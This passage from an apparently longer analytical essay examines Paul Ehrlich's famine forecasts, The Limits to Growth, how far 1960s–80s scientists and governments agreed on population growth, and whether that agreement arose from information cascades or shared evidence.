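If the Paddocks were wrong about Indian harvests, this policy could have caused the famine they predicted. The risk of a self-fulfilling forecast was a reason to demand strong evidence before acting. Ehrlich nevertheless praised the brothers' courage and endorsed a form of their plan the following year.

### The forecast in *The Population Bomb*

The first edition of Ehrlich's book opens with "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." He then predicts famines in the 1970s and says that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever crash programs anyone starts now. A 1969 review in Fifth Estate's *Earth Read-Out* quoted the passage and approved of its bluntness.

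Ehrlich gave several different dates. In December 1967, five months before the book came out, he published a similar warning in New Scientist. The Montreal Gazette's Reuters report on it, *American Scientist Sees Millions Dying of Hunger* (1967), gives a period of fifteen years.

| Text | When Ehrlich expected the famines |
|---|---|
| New Scientist article, December 1967 | between 1970 and 1985 |
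| *The Population Bomb*, 1968, opening | the 1970s |
| *The Population Bomb*, 1968, first chapter | "in the next decade or so" |
| *The Population Bomb*, revised edition of 1971, opening | the 1970s and 1980s |

The 1971 edition of *The Population Bomb* extended Ehrlich's famine forecast by ten years. This was partly a return to his 1967 forecast, since the opening of the first edition had covered a shorter period than any other version he published.

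Ehrlich made other changes in the revised edition of *The Population Bomb*. In 1968 he had written that at least 3.5 million people would starve that year, a "mere handful" compared with the numbers that would be starving "in a decade or so". In 1971 he raised the minimum to ten million for each year of the 1970s and moved the far larger numbers to "before the end of the century". The new minimum comes to 100 million over the decade, less than the "hundreds of millions" he had first predicted for the 1970s. He kept the claim that "the next nine years will probably tell the story", which moved its deadline from 1977 to 1980.

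Deaths from famine are also hard to count. Ehrlich explained that starving people often die of diseases their weakened bodies cannot fight, and that records in poor countries were unreliable. He quoted one estimate that five million Indian children died of malnutrition each year, and another that 3.5 million people starved worldwide each year. The first figure is larger because it covers a broader class of deaths. Checking his forecast means choosing between these ways of counting, and the narrower one is the more natural choice because he wrote of famines.

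The first chapter is more careful than the opening. Ehrlich wrote that the current level of misery would last for perhaps two more decades if the optimists were right, and that massive famines would come "possibly in the early 1970's, certainly by the early 1980's" if the pessimists were. He thought most of the evidence favored the pessimists and advised people to plan as if they were right. That was a defensible judgment in 1968, but in the opening he turned it into a certainty. Smithsonian magazine's *The Book That Incited a Worldwide Fear of Overpopulation* describes the book as "quickly written", which may explain why the two passages differ.

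### Why Ehrlich expected no rescue

Ehrlich had good grounds to expect rapid population growth, since roughly 40% of people in the poor countries were under 15 and had yet to have children. He then considered ways to produce more food and rejected most of them. He argued that nearly all the good land was already in use and that the rest was too dry, too cold or too poor. In 1954 the Soviet Union had started growing grain on the dry plains of Kazakhstan, with disastrous results. At Iata in the Brazilian Amazon, a government farming settlement failed within five years because the cleared soil hardened into something like pavement. He also doubted that desalted seawater could irrigate the deserts, because the industry's most hopeful forecast for 1984 was 20 billion gallons a day worldwide, a thirtieth of what the United States alone would need.

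He thought fishing might yield twice as much, but only if countries cooperated, and the history of whaling gave him little hope of that. Whalers had reduced the blue whales around Antarctica from about 140,000 before 1940 to at most 2,000 in 1963, while an international commission was supposed to be protecting them.

All of these objections concern new places to find food, so they do not rule out getting more from existing fields. Ehrlich thought this the most promising approach, and he knew that new varieties of wheat and rice could at least double yields under good conditions. But farmers had only just started growing them on a large scale, and he feared that pests would destroy them. He concluded that it was wise to accept the more pessimistic estimates until the new crops had proved themselves. This is sensible advice for a government, but it does not show that the crops would fail or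 arrive too late, as the opening forecast of famine required.

Ehrlich relied largely on India to argue that birth rates would not fall. India had run an official birth control program since 1951. In ten months, one team responsible for 59,000 villagers had performed 47 vasectomies and fitted 27 women with intrauterine devices. Rumors had spread that the devices caused cancer or traveled through the blood to the brain. Ehrlich wrote that after sixteen years of effort, India's population growth had risen from about 1.3% a year to nearly 3%.

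That last comparison is weaker than it looks. Death rates had been falling, as Ehrlich explained elsewhere in the book, so growth could speed up even while couples were having fewer children. The 3% figure was also too high, since the censuses of 1961 and 1971 imply about 2.2%. And the failure of a government program does not show that people will keep wanting large families. Ehrlich accepted that Taiwan and South Korea were going through the demographic transition, but he thought it foolish to count on the same elsewhere in Asia or in Africa or Latin America. In the 1971 edition he wrote that there was "no sign" of a transition in most poor countries. The decline in birth rates was only beginning, so he had some excuse for missing it.

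Birth rates, however, hardly mattered to whether there would be a famine in the 1970s. India's official goal was to cut births from 40 per thousand people a year to 25. If it had done so overnight in 1968, its population seven years later would have been only about 10% smaller, and the difference would have been entirely small children, who eat little. Harvests could change much faster. Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s therefore depended on his assumption about yields, though his assumption about births matters for his claims about the end of the century.

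### Scenarios mistaken for predictions

The second chapter of *The Population Bomb* contains three imagined histories of the coming years, which Ehrlich called "just possibilities, not predictions". In the first, a war over Thailand leads to a Chinese nuclear attack that kills more than 100 million Americans. In the second, a nuclear war makes the northern two-thirds of the Earth uninhabitable, the last humans slowly die out in the south, and cockroaches are the most intelligent survivors. Ehrlich did therefore imagine human extinction in 1968, but he labelled it as a scenario and made nuclear war the cause. In the third, which he called cheerful, the United States stops sending food to India and Egypt, and as many as half a billion people starve. (He gives this as a fifth of the world's population, but it was about a seventh.)

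Ehrlich's defenders, such as Ed Darrell in his blog post *Pure political smear from Walter Williams* (2011), use the label to argue that he was describing what would happen if nobody acted. James Hanley, a reader, replied that disaster comes in every scenario and only the way it comes differs. Hanley is right about the famines. All three scenarios include them, and Ehrlich wrote in his own voice in the first chapter that "there will be famines." The details, such as the war in Thailand, are only illustrations, and it would be unfair to score them as forecasts.

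Darrell wrote the post to find the source of a much-repeated claim. The economist Walter Williams had written that Ehrlich predicted 65 million Americans would starve to death between 1980 and 1989 and the US population would fall to 22.6 million by 1999. Darrell could not find this in *The Population Bomb*, but another reader, Alex Cull, traced it to "Looking Backward from 2000 A.D.", which Ehrlich wrote for The Progressive in 1970. The piece is written as a report to the president, dated January 1, 2000, from a fictional Secretary of Population and the Environment. Besides the famine deaths, the secretary reports that a virus killed 125 million Americans and that nearly four billion people died worldwide.

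Ehrlich therefore did write these numbers, but in a piece of fiction meant as a warning. Critics still present them as a forecast. CathNews' *The unrealised horrors of the population explosion* (2015) presents them this way, and in 2026 Michael Fumento, writing for RealClearMarkets, listed the 65 million among the claims of the 1968 book. Fumento also lists a prediction that American life expectancy would drop to 42 years by 1980, which comes from "Eco-Catastrophe!", another imagined history that Ehrlich published in the magazine Ramparts in 1969.

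Ehrlich supposedly also said that he would "take even money" that England would not exist in the year 2000, but this remark is harder to trace. Neither CathNews nor Fumento gives a source, though Fumento dates it to 1970. Writers who do name a source usually cite a speech in London, which some date to 1969 and others to 1971. Without a text or recording of the speech, nobody can confirm the wording. If he did say it, he was putting the chance at 50%, which was far too high but not a flat prediction.

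Fumento traces Ehrlich's prediction that "sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come" to a 1970 CBS broadcast. By "the end" Ehrlich meant "an utter breakdown of the capacity of the planet to support humanity." If Fumento reports the broadcast accurately, critics can fairly cite this prediction, because Ehrlich was speaking for himself rather than describing a fictional scenario, and his deadline passed in 1985.

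### *The Limits to Growth*

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote *The Limits to Growth* for the Club of Rome, an international group of business people, officials and scientists. Donella Meadows was the lead author, and her husband, Dennis Meadows, directed the project. The team built a computer model called World3, which calculates the state of the whole world step by step from 1900 to 2100.

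World3 simulates population, food, industrial capital (factories and machines), nonrenewable resources and pollution. Capital produces goods, and industry reinvests part of them in more capital, so output compounds. Some of the goods go to farms as fertilizer and machinery, which raises food production, but each addition raises it by less. Better food and health care lengthen lives. Industry and farming also cause pollution, which after a delay shortens lives and damages crops. Industry uses up a fixed stock of minerals and fuels. As the best deposits run out, companies need more capital to extract what is left, which leaves less for making everything else.

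A little arithmetic shows why growth in the model stops so abruptly. Let *f* be the share of capital tied up in getting resources. In World3 the remaining capital produces a third of its own value in goods each year, and about a fourteenth of all capital wears out. Suppose industry reinvests 30% of its output, a round figure chosen only for illustration. Capital then grows each year by

0.3 × (1 − *f*) / 3 − 1/14

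| Original resources remaining | *f* in World3 | Yearly growth of capital |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | +1.9% |
| 40% | 20% | +0.9% |
| 30% | 50% | −2.1% |

Using up another fifth of the original stock is enough to turn steady growth into steady decline. With less industry, farms get less fertilizer and machinery, food production falls, and death rates rise.

*The Limits to Growth* called the model run with no major change in policy the "standard run". In it, industrial output per person starts to fall around 2015, and population around 2030. The book warned that the exact dates meant little, and its graph marked only 1900 and 2100 on the time axis. In a run with twice the resources, industry grows for longer and pollution causes the collapse instead. The book's main conclusion was that, if the trends of the time continued, growth would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred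 years", or by 2072.

Many people remember the book as a failed prediction for the 1970s or soon after. Reason, for instance, describes it as projecting "imminent economic collapse". Part of the confusion comes from a table of how long known reserves of various minerals would last. If reserves would last *s* years at the current rate of use, and use grows at a rate *r*, they run out after

ln(*r* × *s* + 1) / *r* years

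The Limits to Growth (1972) calculated that known oil reserves would last 31 years at the rate of use at the time, or 20 years if use grew 3.9% a year. The same table shows that with this growth, five times the known reserves would last 50 years, only two and a half times as long. The comparison was meant to show how little extra time a large discovery adds when use keeps compounding. Critics who quote only the 20-year figure treat it as a prediction that oil would run out around 1990.

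World3 is also less rigid than Ehrlich's argument. Couples in the model want fewer children as they grow richer, and farmers get higher yields when they invest more. Its strict assumptions are that the stock of resources is fixed from the start and that there are no prices that could rise with scarcity and encourage people to find substitutes. Much of the dispute about *The Limits to Growth* is over whether those assumptions are realistic.

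Several researchers have since compared World3 with the historical record. In 2008 Graham Turner, an Australian scientist, found that data for 1970 to 2000 followed the standard run fairly closely. This result, which supporters of the book often cite, is weak evidence for the predicted collapse because the standard run still shows growth in those years. A model with no limits could have matched much of the data.

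Gaya Herrington, a sustainability researcher, repeated the comparison in 2021 with newer data and later versions of the scenarios. Two scenarios fitted best. One assumes twice the resources of the standard run and ends in a collapse caused by pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a much milder decline. Growth stops in both within a decade or two of her study. The two scenarios are so similar until around 2020 that she could not tell from her data which was more accurate.

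## How far scientists and governments agreed

The strong form of the skeptics' argument begins with the claim that most of the relevant experts in the 1960s and 1970s expected population growth to bring catastrophe. That claim mixes three beliefs that people at the time often held separately:

1. The population was growing too fast, and governments should help to slow it.
2. Hundreds of millions of people would starve within a decade or so.
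3. Governments would be justified in forcing people to have fewer children.

Ehrlich predicted famine, called for lower birth rates and supported compulsion if voluntary measures failed. The Paddocks expected famine by 1975, but they proposed rationing food aid rather than limiting births. The Princeton demographer Ansley Coale helped write a 1963 report that called for lower birth rates but did not predict famine and recommended only voluntary measures.

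### The belief that growth was too fast

In 1963 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government on science, published a report on population growth. The Academy's president called uncontrolled population growth "one of the most critical issues of our time." In the main chapter, *World Population Problems*, Coale and seven other scientists calculated that growth of 2% a year would turn three billion people into more than 150 billion within two centuries. They concluded that either the birth rate had to fall or "the death rate must go back up."

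Nobody could reasonably dispute this, but it has little bearing on the next few decades. The panel's more practical argument was economic. For income per person to double in 30 years, it has to grow by 2.3% a year. If the population also grows by 3% a year, total output has to grow by about 5.3% a year. That takes more investment in factories, irrigation and schools, but parents with many children find it hard to save, and governments find it hard to tax them. The panel cited an estimate that gradually halving the rate of childbearing over 30 years would add about 40% to income per consumer.

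A 1958 study of India by Coale and the economist Edgar Hoover had reached the same figure. The historian Emily Klancher Merchant (2022), in *Environmental Malthusianism and demography*, points out that the study was a simulation whose starting assumptions entirely determined its result, and that the Academy's panel repeated this result without further research. Two of the eight panel members worked for the Population Council, a private organization that promoted family planning abroad and helped fund the project. The report is therefore good evidence of what leading demographers believed, but it adds little evidence that they were right.

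Officials used stronger language. President Lyndon Johnson claimed in 1967 that five dollars of family planning aid would do many poor countries more good than a hundred dollars of development aid, as Nick Eberstadt recounted in The Wilson Quarterly (1986). Robert McNamara, president of the World Bank, compared the threat of population growth to that of nuclear war.

Scholars who doubted that population growth was harmful got little hearing in the 1960s and 1970s. The economist Allen Kelley (1986), in *The Population Explosion*, described the debate in those decades as "largely closed" and wrote that people saw such scholars as "radicals to be tolerated possibly, but certainly not to be believed." He also said that a second Academy report, *Rapid Population Growth* (1971), found almost no benefit in larger populations and about 16 reasons to prefer smaller ones. Kelley was arguing for a milder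 view, so his summary may be ungenerous. But an article in The New York Review of Books supports his memory of the period, saying that the fierce dispute over population in the 1980s would hardly have been conceivable around 1970.

Skeptics are therefore right that American scientists and officials broadly agreed on the need for slower growth. They did not all agree on why.

### Biologists and demographers

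Merchant argues that historians have created a false impression of scientific consensus by treating everyone who worried about population as one group. She distinguishes natural scientists, who worried about the earth's resources, from demographers and economists, who worried about the development of poor countries.

The division between biologists and statisticians over population growth goes back to the 1920s. The biologist Raymond Pearl treated a nation's population as a single organism that grows until it nears the limit of its food supply. Alfred Lotka and Louis Dublin, statisticians at an insurance company, worked from the birth and death rates of people at each age. Both sides saw that American population growth was slowing. Pearl took this to mean that the country was nearly full, while Lotka and Dublin feared that its population would shrink. In the 1930s the population grew more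 slowly than the biologists had predicted, even though food was abundant. The statisticians' methods became the basis of demography, and Pearl gave up his theory.

After the Second World War, demographers also began to worry about overpopulation. They thought a country had a problem if its population grew faster than its economy, and their theory included no natural limit, whereas Vogt and later Ehrlich thought the world had too many people for its soil, water and food. Frank Notestein, who led population research at Princeton, at first blamed foreign companies for taking profits out of poor countries, and he proposed independence and local control of the economy as the remedy. He found little support for this in the United States and soon recommended family planning instead.

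In the 1950s and 1960s, demographers and neo-Malthusians both supported family planning in Asia, Africa and Latin America, especially the use of intrauterine devices. Popular fear of overpopulation also brought demographers research money, and most of them kept their doubts about the neo-Malthusians to themselves.

The alliance began to break down in the late 1960s, when Ehrlich and his allies decided that voluntary family planning was too slow and that the United States was overpopulated too. In his 1968 presidential address to the Population Association of America, Coale opposed a campaign for fewer American births and complained that it had become fashionable to blame population growth for "almost every national failure or shortcoming." Five years earlier he had signed the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement*, which said that uncontrolled growth made "nearly all our economic,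 social, and political problems" harder to solve.

Coale now argued that a country with half as many people could still poison its air and water if nobody restricted the discharge of waste. Notestein told the same association in 1970 that pollution had grown far faster than population. The Chicago demographer Philip Hauser called the population explosion "a smoke screen" that hid more urgent problems such as slums and racism. The president of the Population Council privately described Ehrlich's organization, Zero Population Growth, as "a cult paying lip service to ecology." Ehrlich wrote to a colleague that the Council's leaders hated him.

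Merchant shows convincingly that the two groups disagreed. But the demographers she quotes mainly objected to blaming American pollution and unrest on population, and to limiting births by force. They were not telling the public that India would be able to feed itself, and Coale and Notestein kept promoting family planning in poor countries. Merchant's evidence strongly suggests that scientists had no consensus on population and the environment, but it also confirms that both groups wanted lower birth rates in poor countries.

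Her account also helps explain why outsiders could overestimate the agreement. The demographers made most of their criticisms at professional meetings, while Ehrlich made his case on television.

### The belief that mass famine was close

The Academy's panel was much calmer about India in 1963 than Ehrlich was five years later. It expected India's population of 450 million to double in 25 or 30 years if the birth rate did not fall. Agricultural experts thought India could double its farm output in 20 to 25 years. The panel concluded that for at least a generation "India's economic output probably can stay ahead" of its fastest likely population growth.

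The margin was thin. Doubling in 25 to 30 years means growth of about 2.3% to 2.8% a year, and doubling in 20 to 25 years means about 2.8% to 3.5%. At worst, the two rates would be equal, leaving India with nothing extra for a run of bad harvests.

The monsoon then failed twice, and official warnings became more urgent. Johnson's Science Advisory Committee had a panel study the world food problem, and Donald Hornig (1967) passed on its conclusions in *Letter From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*. The panel thought that solving the problem would take "a massive, long-range, innovative effort unprecedented in human history." It concluded that "for the immediate future, the food supply is critical." The panel said population control programs had to start at once, but it expected them to help only after 1985.

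These conclusions were alarming but less pessimistic than Ehrlich's forecast. The panel thought a very large effort could solve the problem, while Ehrlich thought it was too late for any crash program to prevent mass starvation. A scientist named Schmitt, who read all three volumes of the panel's report while preparing a talk on the physical resources for growing food, thought it struck "a realistic middle ground."

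Scientists could want slower population growth without expecting famine. Roger Revelle, the oceanographer who chaired the committee behind the Academy's 1971 report, estimated a few years later that the world's farmland could in principle feed about 40 billion people. In the mid-1970s study *Potential Implications of Trends in World Population, Food Production, and Climate*, CIA analysts expected food to become "a problem of over-riding priority," but they considered the consequences under two assumptions, normal weather and a cooling climate.

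Some evidence does suggest that pessimism was widespread. Kelley recalled that "everyone was pessimistic" about India and that people generally predicted mass starvation there. He was speaking loosely, and about twenty years later, but Bean and Ewell, the specialists Ehrlich quoted, were also pessimistic.

Committee reports are also an imperfect guide to what individual scientists believed, because members who disagree tend to settle on wording that all of them can sign. A panel on which a third of the members expected mass famine might still have written only that the food supply was critical. The reports do show that the leading advisory bodies looked at the same harvests as Ehrlich and did not endorse his forecast.

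The evidence for the skeptics' first premise depends on what "catastrophe" means. Most American experts who wrote on the subject probably expected one in the sense that rapid population growth would keep poor countries poor. The premise needs much better evidence than the sales of Ehrlich's book if the word means hundreds of millions of deaths from famine by about 1980.

### The belief that compulsion was justified

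In the prologue to *The Population Bomb*, Ehrlich called for population control in the United States "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail." The biologist Garrett Hardin argued for compulsion more fully in "The Tragedy of the Commons," published in *Science* in 1968. He described herders who share a pasture. Each gets the whole profit from adding a cow but bears only a small part of the damage to the grass, so they all add cows until they ruin it. Hardin thought parents in a welfare state were in a similar position, because taxpayers shared the cost of their children. He argued that appeals to conscience would not work because the people who ignored them would have the most children. He proposed "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of people affected."

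Hardin's argument is strongest where other people pay much of the cost of raising a child. Most of the countries with the fastest-growing populations had hardly any welfare state, and parents bore most of the cost. They might still overuse shared land or crowd the schools, but Hardin's main example did not fit them.

Kingsley Davis, one of the few prominent demographers on Ehrlich's side, had a different objection to voluntary programs. He argued in 1967 that family planning helps couples have the number of children they want, and that couples in poor countries wanted too many for population growth to stop. A government that accepted his argument could still avoid force, for example by helping women find paid work or rewarding people who married later.

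The official panels wanted voluntary programs. The National Academy of Sciences' 1963 panel asked in its *Conclusions* for people to have the fullest possible access to information on family planning "as a basis for making their own decisions." President Nixon's Commission on Population Growth and the American Future studied the country's population growth for two years. In its report, *Population and The American Future* (1972), the chairman said that the country would gain no substantial benefits from more people, but the commission recommended only "gradual stabilization of our population through voluntary means."

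Coale thought that forcing people to use contraception was "more likely to bring down the government than the birth rate." He said this in 1988, eleven years after Indian voters removed a government that had run a mass sterilization campaign, so hindsight may have made his wording stronger. But Merchant's account is strong evidence that Coale and most other demographers opposed compulsion at the time.

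Most demographers rejected compulsion in principle, but they were less careful about pressure that fell short of law. Merchant calls the programs they supported "nominally voluntary," since officials promoted small families with propaganda and some programs imposed contraception on women who did not want it.

### Economists who doubted the alarm

Some of the best critics published before Ehrlich did. In *Transforming Traditional Agriculture* (1964), the Chicago economist Theodore Schultz argued that poor farmers already made good use of what they had. He concluded that telling them to work harder or manage better would achieve little. Better seed, fertilizer and education would achieve much more, he argued, and farmers would adopt new methods if they were profitable. His argument is directly relevant to Ewell's forecast, which assumed that Indian farmers would learn too slowly.

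Ester Boserup, a Danish economist, argued in *The Conditions of Agricultural Growth* (1965) that population growth can cause harvests to grow, which reversed the direction of cause and effect that Malthus had assumed. She described farmers who clear a plot, plant it for a year or two and then leave it to recover for perhaps twenty. When their numbers grow, they have to return to it sooner, so they start to weed, manure, plow and irrigate. The same land then feeds more people, although each hour of work may produce less. But Boserup warned that crowded countries with very rapid population growth might fail to make the necessary investments, and India in 1965 was such a country.

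The economist Simon Kuznets questioned whether population growth harmed development. In 1967 he compared countries and found no clear link between population growth and growth in output per person. If population growth greatly slowed development, output per person should have tended to grow more slowly in the countries with the fastest-growing populations.

However, a missing correlation does not prove that there is no effect. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz (1993), in *Are There Ecological Limits to Population?*, warns that "weak data by no means imply weak effect." If a well-run country improves both its clinics and its factories, for example, fewer people die, so its population grows faster while incomes rise. The benefits of good government could then hide any harm from faster population growth. Kuznets's comparison was better evidence against very large effects than against moderate ones.

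Donald Bogue, a demographer at the University of Chicago, made the boldest prediction among the critics. In "The End of the Population Explosion" (1967), he argued that world population growth would slow every year and be at or near zero by about 2000. He pointed out that couples in poor countries told interviewers they wanted smaller families, that governments now supported birth control, and that contraceptives had improved. Bogue was right that growth was about to slow, but it was still more than 1% a year in the early 2000s. He was part of the family planning movement, and he disagreed with Ehrlich because he expected its programs to work.

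The Australian economist Colin Clark was more optimistic still. He wrote in 1958 that if people in the very distant future outgrew the earth's capacity to produce food, they would be skilled and rich enough to "build themselves artificial satellites to live on." That prediction was as speculative as anything in Ehrlich's scenarios, but Clark's estimates of how much food existing land could produce were a more serious reply to the forecast of famine.

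Barry Commoner, a biologist, was as worried about pollution as Ehrlich but blamed it on technology. In *The Closing Circle* (1971) he argued that new production methods and rising consumption had caused almost all of the increase in American pollution since the Second World War. Ehrlich and the physicist John Holdren described environmental damage in the same year with the formula

*I* = *P* × *A* × *T*

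where *I* is the damage, *P* the population, *A* consumption per person and *T* the damage from each unit of consumption. The American population grew by about 42% between 1946 and 1968. Suppose, for illustration, that some pollutant increased tenfold over the same years. Consumption and technology must then have multiplied it by 10 / 1.42, or about 7. Without population growth it would have risen from 1 unit to 7 instead of from 1 to 10.

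Without population growth, 3 of the 9 extra units would not have appeared, so in that sense it explains about a third of the increase. But population growth multiplied the total by only 1.42, while everything else multiplied it by 7. Commoner and Ehrlich could accept the same figures and still disagree about how much to blame population. By either measure, cleaner production offered more than a smaller population did. Their dispute was not about famine, which shows how much the objections to Ehrlich varied.

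Julian Simon, an American economist who later won a bet with Ehrlich about metal prices, was the most famous critic of the warnings, but his criticism came late. He had promoted birth control in the 1960s, and he published *The Economics of Population Growth* in 1977 and *The Ultimate Resource* in 1981. In the second book he argued that shortages raise prices, which leads people to find new supplies and substitutes, and that a larger population has more people who can find them. *Can There Be Too Much Human Capital?*, written after the UN's 1992 environment conference, still describes him as the most prominent of relatively few people taking the contrary view.

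Most of these critics were established scholars. Kuznets won the Nobel prize in economics in 1971 and Schultz in 1979. Kelley's remark about tolerated radicals may describe how officials treated the critics' conclusions, but it is misleading about their standing as scholars. A reader in 1968 could have found an expert case against the famine forecast.

### The governments that objected at Bucharest

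The world's governments met in Bucharest in August 1974 for a United Nations conference on population. The American delegation, led by the retired general William Draper, wanted every country to accept numerical targets for its birth rate. The Population Council's demographers, who advised the UN, wanted governments to promise contraception to everyone who wanted it.

Nonaligned governments, which belonged to neither Cold War bloc, joined communist and Catholic governments in rejecting both proposals. The nonaligned governments blamed poverty on an unfair world economy and wanted more control over the terms of international trade. The UN General Assembly had endorsed that demand earlier that year in its plan for a New International Economic Order. Karan Singh, who led India's delegation, supplied the slogan "development is the best contraceptive."

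Many of the governments that objected had already accepted American help with family planning, as Merchant notes, and India had its own program. They rejected the idea, however, that fewer births would cure poverty. Their votes are poor evidence on the scientific question, because communist governments had a doctrine to defend, Catholic ones opposed contraception, and poor countries stood to gain from better terms of trade. But the votes do show that the world's governments did not all agree with Washington. The agreement of the early 1970s was strongest in the United States, where Ehrlich, Coale and most of the other people in this dispute lived and worked.

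### The Academy's more cautious report of 1986

At the next UN population conference, in Mexico City in 1984, the United States nearly reversed its position and played down the harm from population growth. By then, the National Academy of Sciences had started another study through its research arm, the National Research Council. In the preface to the council's report, *Population Growth and Economic Development* (1986), the chair of the council's population committee reported "little support for either the most alarmist or the most complacent views" of the economic effects.

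The working group still thought that slower growth would help most developing countries. It calculated that if the labor force grew one percentage point more slowly, income per person would grow about half a point faster. Over 30 years this adds up to

1.005³⁰ ≈ 1.16

or a gain of 16%. The group had in mind a fall in the birth rate from 37 to 27 per thousand people. A gradual halving from about 40, as in the estimate that the 1963 panel cited, comes to a similar average reduction over 30 years, but the estimated gain then was about 40%. The comparison is rough, partly because the older figure measured income per consumer rather than per person. It still suggests that the experts had cut the expected benefit by more than half.

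One reason was that the National Research Council group found little evidence that a country's savings rate depends on its population growth or the ages of its people. Coale and Hoover had assumed that rapid population growth leaves a country with less to invest. The group also thought that markets and government policies usually mattered more than population. It supported voluntary family planning, partly because this helps couples have the number of children they want, but found it harder to justify "drastic financial or legal restrictions on childbearing."

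This makes the skeptics' argument harder to complete, because its first two premises together require that the same experts who agreed were also badly wrong. Most experts believed that slower population growth would help poor countries, and a weaker form of that belief still held in 1986. Ehrlich's forecast of hundreds of millions of deaths failed most clearly, but the Academy had never adopted it. Exaggerating the economic harm of population growth is a much smaller error than predicting those deaths.

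The 1986 report did not end the disagreement among scientists. In 1992 the presidents of the Academy and of Britain's Royal Society jointly warned that, if population growth continued as predicted and people did not change their ways, science and technology "may not be able to prevent" irreversible environmental damage or continued poverty for much of the world. Economists had dominated the 1986 working group, while natural scientists led the two academies. Keyfitz thinks economists and biologists disagree partly because they study different periods. Economists look at the last two or three centuries, in which people repeatedly overcame shortages. Biologists look much further back and regard those centuries as an exception that may not last.

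## Whether the belief spread by herding

By the mid-1960s most American population experts thought population was growing too fast, and some people who studied food expected mass famine. The strong form of the skeptics' argument holds only if the experts agreed mainly because of herding. The theory of information cascades explains how sensible people can herd into a mistake, and its predictions can be compared with what happened.

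### How a cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes a model in which people decide one after another whether to adopt something. Each person has some private evidence about whether it is worth adopting and sees what everyone earlier chose, but not the evidence behind those choices.

Suppose the people in line are experts deciding whether to endorse a famine forecast. At the start the forecast is as likely to be true as false, and each expert's own evidence points to the right answer two times in three.

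1. The first expert has nothing else to go on and follows their own evidence.
2. The second expert can tell from this choice what evidence the first one had. If the second expert's evidence agrees with it, they make the same choice. If not, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second expert tosses a coin.
3. If the first two made the same choice, the third copies them, even with evidence against it. The first expert certainly had evidence for that choice and the second probably did, which outweighs one piece on the other side.
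4. The fourth expert learns nothing from the third, who would have made that choice anyway. The fourth therefore copies too, and so does everyone after that.
5. If the first two made different choices, their evidence cancels out and the third expert starts afresh.

The chance that the first two experts both choose correctly is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9

The second term covers the case in which the second expert has misleading evidence but the coin lands the right way. The chance that both choose wrongly is

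(1/3 × 1/3) + (1/3 × 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9

In the remaining 2/9 of cases they disagree and the process starts again. For every five cascades that settle on the right answer, two settle on the wrong one, so a cascade is wrong 2/7 of the time, or about 29%. If each person's evidence is right with probability *p*, the chance of a correct cascade is

*p*(*p* + 1) / (2(1 − *p* + *p*²))

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
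|---|---|
| One expert alone | 33% |
| A long line of experts in a cascade | 29% |
| A majority of 3 experts who cannot see one another's choices | 26% |
| A majority of 11 such experts | 12% |

A thousand experts in a cascade are hardly more reliable than one, and less reliable than three who vote independently. Cascades also start quickly. In this example, the chance that ten experts decide without starting one is (2/9)⁵, or about 1 in 1,800.

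In the cascade model, people see only what others chose. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) compares this with a case in which people also see the evidence each earlier person had. The evidence then accumulates, and people far down the line almost always choose correctly. Scientists publish their data and reasoning, so a cascade should be harder to start among them than among diners choosing a restaurant, provided they read each other's work.

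Cascades are also fragile, because they reflect the evidence of only the first few people, however many others join. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a single piece of public evidence can break a cascade, even if that evidence is slightly weaker than each person's private evidence.

### Conformity and shared funders

People may also agree in public because disagreeing could hurt their reputation. An expert who doubts a forecast might keep quiet to avoid ridicule, or to seem as capable as the colleagues who endorse it. In a cascade, people sincerely conclude that others know better. Conformity is also harder to break than a cascade, because the pressure on dissenters grows as more people join.

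Experts who ignore one another can still agree because they share a funder. If one foundation chooses the questions, trains the students and pays for the data, its assumptions can end up in everyone's work. Like herding, this makes agreement weaker evidence than it looks, though it isn't herding in the strict sense.

| Why people agree | What happens to contrary evidence | Likely effect of several good harvests |
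|---|---|---|
| Information cascade | People set it aside because others seem to know better | The agreement soon breaks up |
| Conformity | People notice it but keep quiet | Little public change at first |
| Shared funders | Few people have the money to look for it | Little change while the money continues |
| Common evidence | Everyone takes it into account | Everyone becomes somewhat more hopeful |

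### The sources of the famine forecast

Ehrlich relied on other people's studies of harvests. In *The Population Bomb*, he took world food figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and estimates of deaths from a New Republic article and a campaign group called the Population Crisis Committee. On India's prospects, he quoted Louis Bean, who had analyzed past harvests, and Raymond Ewell, who gave an opinion based on long experience of the country.

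The Paddocks had made their own argument a year earlier, and President Johnson's science advisers had commissioned a three-volume study. That makes about four separate judgments of the food problem, and the advisers' panel was less pessimistic than the others.

These people were judging the same few years of harvests and the same population growth, and had not simply copied one another. Their agreement therefore fits shared evidence better than a cascade, though it is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. The pessimists also shared the belief that farmers would be slow to raise yields. Past harvests could not settle that question, so the pessimists might have picked up the belief from one another.

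Ehrlich treated other people's opinions as evidence. He wrote that he had "yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation" who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. Yet he had just quoted an Indian diplomat, Madan Kaul, who hoped for that, and he dismissed Kaul's view as a habit of hoping. Kaul and Bean had spoken at the same conference on hunger, so Ehrlich knew of more than one view and chose between them.

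He also had some evidence of his own, though it was poor. He wrote that he came to understand the population explosion "emotionally" during a taxi ride through a crowded part of Delhi. Smithsonian magazine points out that Delhi had about 2.8 million people in 1966, when Paris had about 8 million. Most of Delhi's newcomers were migrants looking for work, so he could infer little about India's birth rate from the crowds.

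In June 1965 Chester Bowles, the American ambassador to India, was already warning senators of a world famine that could become "the most colossal catastrophe in history." India had just harvested a record crop, and the monsoon had not yet failed. So the droughts cannot have started the belief, although they must have made it far more convincing. This counts against the simplest version of the common-evidence explanation, but Bowles could still have reached the belief from the three flat harvests before the record one and from population growth.

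Part of the belief was much older. Ehrlich and his college friends had passed around Vogt's *Road to Survival*, and Hugh Moore, the businessman whose pamphlet gave Ehrlich his title, had also read it. Two people who draw the same conclusion from one book have not reached it independently, but they aren't herding if they go on to check the book's claims, and Ehrlich did cite newer figures.

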